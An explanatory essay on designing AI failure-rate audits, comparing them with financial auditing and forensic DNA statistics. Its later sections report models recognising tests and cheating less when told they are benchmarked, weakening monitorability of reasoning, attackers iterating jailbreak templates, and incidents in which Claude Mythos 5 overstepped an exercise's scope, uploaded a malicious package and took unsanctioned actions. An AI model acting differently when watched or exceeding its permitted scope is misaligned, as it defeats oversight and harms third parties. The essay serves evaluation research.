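A sealed audit also can't inform the first release decision, because it needs real traffic. It suits a staged release, where a small share of users receive the model first. With a limit of 20 failures per 100,000, the auditor would need to grade about 100,000 of those users' conversations, which has several drawbacks.

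The conversations are private. Williams and colleagues used software to remove account identifiers and identifying details before using any of the conversations, and published only totals. An outside auditor would need to protect users at least as well, although removing details may hide some failures, such as a reply that exposes someone's home address. The auditor also needs access that only the developer can give. As a compromise, the auditor's software could run on the developer's computers and release only the counts, but the auditor would then have to verify that the software processed the real traffic.

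Independent grading may be the hardest condition to meet. deVadoss accepts that a developer who controls the grading can corrupt the audit at its source in a way no statistical method can repair. People can't read 100,000 conversations quickly, so an AI model would have to do most of the grading. The most capable graders may come from the company under audit or one of its competitors.

### OpenAI's preregistered forecasts

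Preregistration means publicly filing hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues did this for their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour, and their record shows how such a plan can change.

Williams and colleagues made their first filing on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It gave a forecast for each category of misbehaviour and fixed the measurement period (7 to 21 days after release), the scoring rule and the statistical tests. After the release, they made their simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they filed new forecasts without changing the rest of the plan. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

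The team then found two mistakes in what it had filed. A coding error had made the forecasts from hard prompts worse. Someone had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the no-change forecast. The table shows the p-values for the simulation against each of these forecasts. A lower value is stronger evidence that the simulation forecasts better.

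| Version | Against the no-change forecast | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues write that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmatory, although it falls below 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance. The record shows that the forecasts made before the release missed that threshold, and that the team did the final analysis after it knew the outcomes. Without this record, the result would look like a successful prediction. Both corrections also went against OpenAI's own method, which makes it less likely that the team was adjusting the analysis to get a better result.

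Fixing the method in advance made the later changes and their effects visible, though it did not prevent the changes. An auditor and a developer could therefore allow amendments as long as they date each one, make it before seeing any outcomes, and also report the result under the earlier version. They should also have someone check the figures, because filing them early does not correct copying mistakes.

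OpenAI's record is weaker because the measurement period had ended before the April amendment. The company already held the conversations, so readers have to trust that nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. Readers would not need that trust if an auditor had held the data until the final forecasts were submitted.

### Preparing for the test

Agreeing on the population of prompts in advance lets the developer prepare for the test, so the auditor should keep the sampled prompts secret. A developer who knows that the test includes coding with credentials may train the model to handle credentials more safely. If the model then does better on fresh prompts from the target distribution, its users benefit too. The test loses its value only if the developer learns the particular prompts, because the model can then pass on those without improving on others.

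Lonkar builds this distinction into a procedure for AI agents that modify themselves. The testers commit to a finished version of the agent, the measures and the analysis before they reveal the audit sample. If anyone uses the results to change the agent, the sample no longer counts as fresh, and the changed version normally needs a new sample. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent.

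If the auditor runs the test through the developer's servers, the prompts can end up in the developer's logs, so the auditor should assume that a prompt is no longer secret after it has been used. New variants of a used template are not much safer than reused prompts, so the auditor should hold back whole templates.

A developer might also focus its safety work on the agreed distribution and neglect other prompts. The auditor can check for this with a smaller, unannounced test on prompts outside that distribution, and report the results separately from the failure rate on the agreed distribution.

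The agreement should cover repeated attempts too. A model whose true failure rate is exactly 20 per 100,000 would pass the 100,000-prompt test about 4% of the time. Over ten fresh tests, its chance of passing at least once is about a third. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 attempts in which some versions of a system were acceptable and others were exactly at the limit. When the auditor applied the same standard each time, at least one version at the limit passed in 23% of sequences. Halving the permitted risk of error at each attempt reduced this to 1%, but only 21% of the acceptable versions then passed. The parties have to decide whether they would rather risk passing a version at the limit or failing an acceptable one, and that decision is easier before the first failed test.

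### What laws and auditing standards require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets many conditions for the annual audits that begin in 2028, but does not specify a test distribution. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the audit provisions do not name, and must describe the methodology in the report. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but may forbid copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings.

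New York's law has no equivalent audit requirement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set risk thresholds and use outside assessors, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027 and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department may therefore ask for more detail.

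Both laws could still make an agreement binding, because they require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a developer wrote its target distribution and release limit into its framework, an Illinois auditor would have to check whether it had kept to them. In New York, a developer that didn't keep to them could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. In both states, a developer that made a material change to its framework would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company has little reason to volunteer for this. The frameworks also concern catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a failure rate from ordinary traffic gives little information about events that rare.

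In the European Union, developers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Staufer and colleagues checked whether 21 governance documents call for nine kinds of information about an evaluation, including its assumptions, its scope and the auditors' access. Of the six sets of official regulations they scored, only the AI Act combined with the Code's third draft, from March 2025, covered all nine. The score doesn't apply to the final Code, and it records only whether a subject appears, not whether developers must state the weight of each prompt group. deVadoss criticises the AI Act's separate assessment of high-risk systems for not specifying how much confidence a claim about a system requires, or how long the claim stays valid.

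Staufer and colleagues propose a checklist of their own, the audit card. It covers which version the auditors tested, what they left out, who will use the system and for what, and which changes would make the result obsolete. None of the 20 evaluation reports they examined included that last item. The card does not cover the weights of prompt groups either, so two auditors could fill it in identically and still report 8 and 70 failures per 100,000. It would need a table of weights to show this difference.

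Financial auditors have more precise rules. They rarely check every transaction, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of an international standard, governs how they sample. (The FRC, or Financial Reporting Council, regulates auditors in the UK.) The standard defines the population as the data from which the auditor selects a sample and "about which the auditor wishes to draw conclusions". Most of its requirements have a clear counterpart in AI testing:

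| Financial audit | AI failure rate |
|---|---|
| Consider the purpose of the test | State the decision |
| Obtain evidence that the population is complete | Check the prompt groups and exclusions against real traffic |
| Define what counts as an error | Fix the grader's instructions |
| Set a tolerable error rate | Agree on the release limit |
| Apply results from one part of the population only to that part | Report a failure rate for each prompt group |

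Two other rules in the standard would be useful in AI audits. If a financial auditor can't check a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, and no other check is possible, the item counts as an error. An AI auditor could likewise count any conversation the developer fails to produce as an error. A financial auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made it highly certain that the error does not represent the rest. A developer who calls a failure a one-off should also have to show that it does not represent the rest.

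The standard leaves the population and the tolerable error rate to the auditor's judgement, not to negotiation with the client. The same rule would protect an AI audit from a developer declaring a prompt distribution that favours it. The protection would be weaker if the developer could choose an auditor known for mild prompt mixes, as it might in Illinois, where the developer hires the auditor. Publishing the chosen distribution and the reasons for it would at least let outsiders compare auditors.

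Financial auditors also have the advantage of sampling from records of a year that has ended, and they can test whether those records are complete. No agreement between an auditor and a developer can supply this advantage, because a release decision concerns prompts that nobody has written yet. The agreement therefore needs an expiry date, after which the developer has to show that the prompt mix still resembles real use.

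## Where the comparison with forensic DNA fails

Unlike DNA, an AI model may behave differently when someone tests it, so an auditor and a developer can agree on the distribution, the grader and the release limit in advance and still get a misleading failure rate. This is one of five differences that limit what AI testers can borrow from forensic science.

### A model may recognise the test

A bloodstain has the same DNA profile whether the laboratory examines it for a trial or for practice. Laboratory staff may take extra care if they know a sample is a proficiency test, so organisers sometimes disguise these tests as ordinary casework. But extra care changes only the laboratory's error rate, not how common the profile is in the population.

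Language models can usually tell a test from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks, each in a fresh session, and asked whether they came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs in each category of traditional test as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Deployment simulations were much closer to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates on this measure and two others.

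A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while taking one. In alignment tests, which look for misconduct such as scheming or cheating, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated ranged from 1.2% to 26.8%, depending on the type of test. In production, the share was 0.018%.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, covers newer models. It reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because considering the possibility is weaker than concluding it.

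Testers learn whether a model thinks it is being tested mainly from its written reasoning, which is becoming a less reliable guide. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working; the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

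How much recognition weakens a test depends on two quantities. Let d be the chance that the model recognises a test prompt, and ε the fraction by which recognition reduces its failure rate. In deVadoss's model of the problem, a system with a real failure rate of r fails in the test at a rate of

r × (1 − dε)

In the earlier example, 3,000 trials without a failure gave a likelihood ratio of about 19.5 in favour of a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 over one of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that the model recognises 90% of the prompts and never fails on those, so that d is 0.9 and ε is 1. Its failure rate in the test is then a tenth of the real one. The probability that it passes all 3,000 trials is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%, if the real rate is 1 in 1,000, and 99.7% if the real rate is 1 in 100,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.997/0.74, or about 1.35. A developer who starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour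 of the lower rate would end with about 5.4 to 1 instead of 78 to 1.

Running 30,000 trials would restore the original ratio if the model recognised each prompt independently of the others, but no number of trials would help if it recognised every prompt of the kind it fails on.

Researchers know less about ε than about d. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that awareness of being tested consists of at least three weakly related traits, so a model that is good at spotting tests need not behave differently in them. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2 linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the report gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour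 changed, or in which direction.

One way to estimate ε is to run the same task with and without a sentence that reveals the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, did this with a task that invites cheating, adding a line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, a relative reduction of about 80%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%, a relative reduction of 7%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. If the models already suspected a test without the extra line, the true effect of recognition is larger.

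The table shows the likelihood ratio after 3,000 trials without a failure for a model that recognises 90% of test prompts.

| Effect of recognition on failures | Failures per 1,000 test prompts, if the real rate is 1 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1 | 19.5 |
| Reduced by 7% | 0.94 | about 16 |
| Reduced by 80% | 0.28 | about 2.3 |
| Eliminated | 0.1 | about 1.35 |
| Doubled | 1.9 | about 280 |

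If the results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 applied here, the same test would be strong evidence about one version and weak evidence about the next. A standard correction is therefore hard to justify.

Recognising a test may even make a model behave worse, as in the last row. The test then overstates the real failure rate, so finding no failures is stronger evidence of safety than it seems. In September 2026, Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, they were much more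 likely to judge the surroundings real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards the answer that let it continue.

Anthropic then recreated the exercise in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake, which this time was true. This belief appears to make harmful actions more likely, so the rates may be higher than in real use.

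Dismissing such failures as play-acting would be a mistake. Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test at AISI, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replicated that test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

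Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the evaluation.

The best remedy before a release is to replay real conversations, which removes most of the cues. The evidence for this is incomplete, because GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations in the comparison by Williams and colleagues. A new model would continue an older model's conversations and might notice the difference in style. After release, a sealed audit avoids this problem. Developers can also try to train models to behave the same whether or not they suspect a test, as Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles. If that succeeded, ε in the formula would be zero and d would no longer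 matter.

### The prompts do not exist yet

The people who could have left a bloodstain were all alive when the crime took place. The court may not know who they were, but its decisions cannot change who was in that group. Allele frequencies also change slowly. The National Research Council committee tabulated six samples of white New Yorkers from between 1931 and 1969, in which the frequency of one blood-group allele stayed between 53% and 57%. A database that is a few years old is therefore usually good enough.

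A failure rate measured before release has to apply to prompts that people will write afterwards, and the release itself influences what they write. In the three-group example, if a better coding tool raised coding with credentials from 1.9% to about 14% of traffic and ordinary chat fell by the same amount, the failure rate would reach the release limit of 20 per 100,000, even though the model had become no more dangerous at any task.

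A lower price can increase the harm by leading people to send more prompts, even if the failure rate stays the same. At 8 failures per 100,000 prompts, 10 million prompts a day produce 800 failures, and 100 million produce 8,000.

Williams and colleagues list other causes of change, including world events, seasonal habits and new connections to other companies' services. A change in privacy rules can also distort the forecast, because it alters which conversations the developer may replay.

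The hacking incidents show that careful testing can miss how a model will behave in a new situation. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehaviour. The company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. deVadoss cites a result that explains why more precise tests of other situations could not have made up for this omission. If the tests miss some share of future use, the worst-case loss from a wrong decision is at least half that share, counting each failure as a loss of 1. This is because the model might fail on all of the untested tasks or on none, and the testers cannot know which.

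A developer can report a failure rate that applies only under stated conditions. deVadoss ties the rate to a frozen configuration, which covers the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. If any of these changes, the claim no longer applies. This works well for a new tool, because the developer knows when it adds one. But users can change what they ask for while the configuration stays the same, so the developer also has to keep measuring each prompt group's share of traffic.

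### Hostile users look for the prompts that fail

Natural selection probably has little effect on forensic loci. Even for DQA, which is associated with genes that selection probably does affect, the National Research Council committee found no important departure from the Hardy–Weinberg proportions. A criminal also can't pick a common DNA profile before committing a crime.

Attackers can choose their prompts and learn from failed attempts. The hypothetical model fails on 1 in 20 hostile prompts. If attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying new prompts has a better than even chance of success within 14 attempts and a 95% chance within 59, which one person could make in an afternoon.

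A prompt that works can also spread. In the earlier example, 5% of hostile prompts use a single template that always works, and the rest never work. If every hostile user adopts the template, the failure rate in that group rises from 5% to 100%. The overall rate under the mild mix then rises from about 8 to about 103 per 100,000, even though the model and the share of hostile prompts haven't changed. The developer may block the template, but attackers will look for another, so no fixed distribution describes their prompts for long.

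Testers could instead report the worst case, the highest failure rate that any single prompt produces, without knowing how common that prompt is. However, they can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst prompt they have found, and Angell and colleagues showed that innocent changes of wording can make a huge difference. Many models probably have at least one prompt that nearly always makes them fail, so the worst case may not distinguish a fragile model from a robust one.

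The effort an attack takes is more informative than the worst-case failure rate. Testers can report how many hours, attempts or dollars a skilled team needed to find a prompt that reliably causes the failure. If the team needs 2 hours for one model and 200 for another, the second is better protected, even though both have a worst-case failure rate of 100%. The result depends on the team's skill and its access to the model. It also becomes obsolete as soon as someone publishes a working prompt, because the next attacker can copy it.

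There is still a case for reporting a failure rate, because many people who misuse a model will type an obvious request and give up when it refuses, and a sample of past traffic describes them reasonably well. An auditor could report that rate for ordinary use and casual misuse, and separately report how much effort a determined attacker would need to make the model fail. Combining the two into one number would require estimating how many attackers will make each level of effort, which cannot be done from past traffic.

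### Caution protects different people

When in doubt, the National Research Council committee preferred to overstate how common a DNA profile is, which protects the defendant. A cautious AI tester likewise overstates the failure rate, but to protect the public. Too much caution in court may let a guilty person go free, whereas too much before a release costs the developer income and keeps a useful product from its users.

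Forensic scientists can often allow a large margin for error. According to the statistics chapter of the same 1996 National Academies report, a tenfold error is unlikely to affect the conclusion when the match probability is 1 in 100 million or less. If the match probability is 1 in a billion and the other evidence gives odds of 1 to 1,000, the final odds are a million to 1, and a tenfold correction lowers them to 100,000 to 1. The same correction raises an estimated failure rate from 8 to 80 per 100,000, four times the release limit.

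Even ordinary sampling error can determine whether a model is released. The chapter calculates that with a database a quarter of the size, the 95% confidence interval for a four-locus match probability would extend by a factor of about 3.6 in either direction. That would hardly matter in court, where the estimate was 1 in 31 million. But if the limit for release is 20 failures per 100,000, the same factor would raise an estimate of 8 per 100,000 to 29, which is enough to block the release. To stay within the limit after a tenfold correction, a developer would have to show a failure rate below 2 per 100,000, which takes about 150,000 independent trials without a failure.

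Overstating the failure rate does not always protect the public either. Suppose the new model has a measured rate of 8 failures per 100,000 and would replace one with a rate of 30. If the auditor multiplies only the new model's rate by ten and blocks it because 80 is higher than 30, users are left with the more dangerous model. Multiplying both rates by ten avoids this mistake, because the new model's 80 is still lower than the old model's 300.

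Forensic values of θ do not carry over to prompts, and even if they did, AI testers could not copy the forensic approach to caution. They have to choose a margin by weighing the harm from a bad release against the harm from needlessly delaying a good one.

### A verdict and a release decision

The two propositions about a DNA match concern a past event, and the court tries to work out which one is true. A release decision concerns future events, and the developer's choice affects them. The developer can release the model to everyone, limit it to a few users or remove its coding tool, and the expected harm differs between these options.

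A likelihood ratio can help testers judge which of two failure rates is more plausible, but it doesn't measure how bad the failures are. The most severe failures may also be too rare to measure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including one, but a product with 100 million conversations would have about ten such failures each month.

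A release decision also has to count benefits. deVadoss shows that a regulator who counts only failures will always prefer to withdraw a system if the fallback, such as human staff, fails less often, however expensive the fallback is. Suppose a model fails 28 times per 100,000 tasks and human staff fail 8 times. Withdrawing the model prevents 20 failures per 100,000 tasks. If each failure does $1,000 of harm, withdrawal prevents 20 cents of harm per task, so it is worthwhile only if the staff cost less than 20 cents more per task than the model. If each failure does $1 million of harm, the staff could cost up to $200 more per task.

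Courts also weigh consequences, and criminal trials require a high standard of proof because convicting an innocent person is widely considered worse than acquitting a guilty one. But the law sets that standard in advance for all criminal cases, while an AI developer may have to strike a new balance for each model and each kind of harm.

Anthropic's account of choosing the final version of Mythos 5 shows how difficult this can be. The company had trained one version with exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so the company chose it. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic called leaving out the exercises a mistake. More precise tests might have shown that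 the difference in behaviour was real, but Anthropic would still have had to decide how much misbehaviour to accept for a more usable model.
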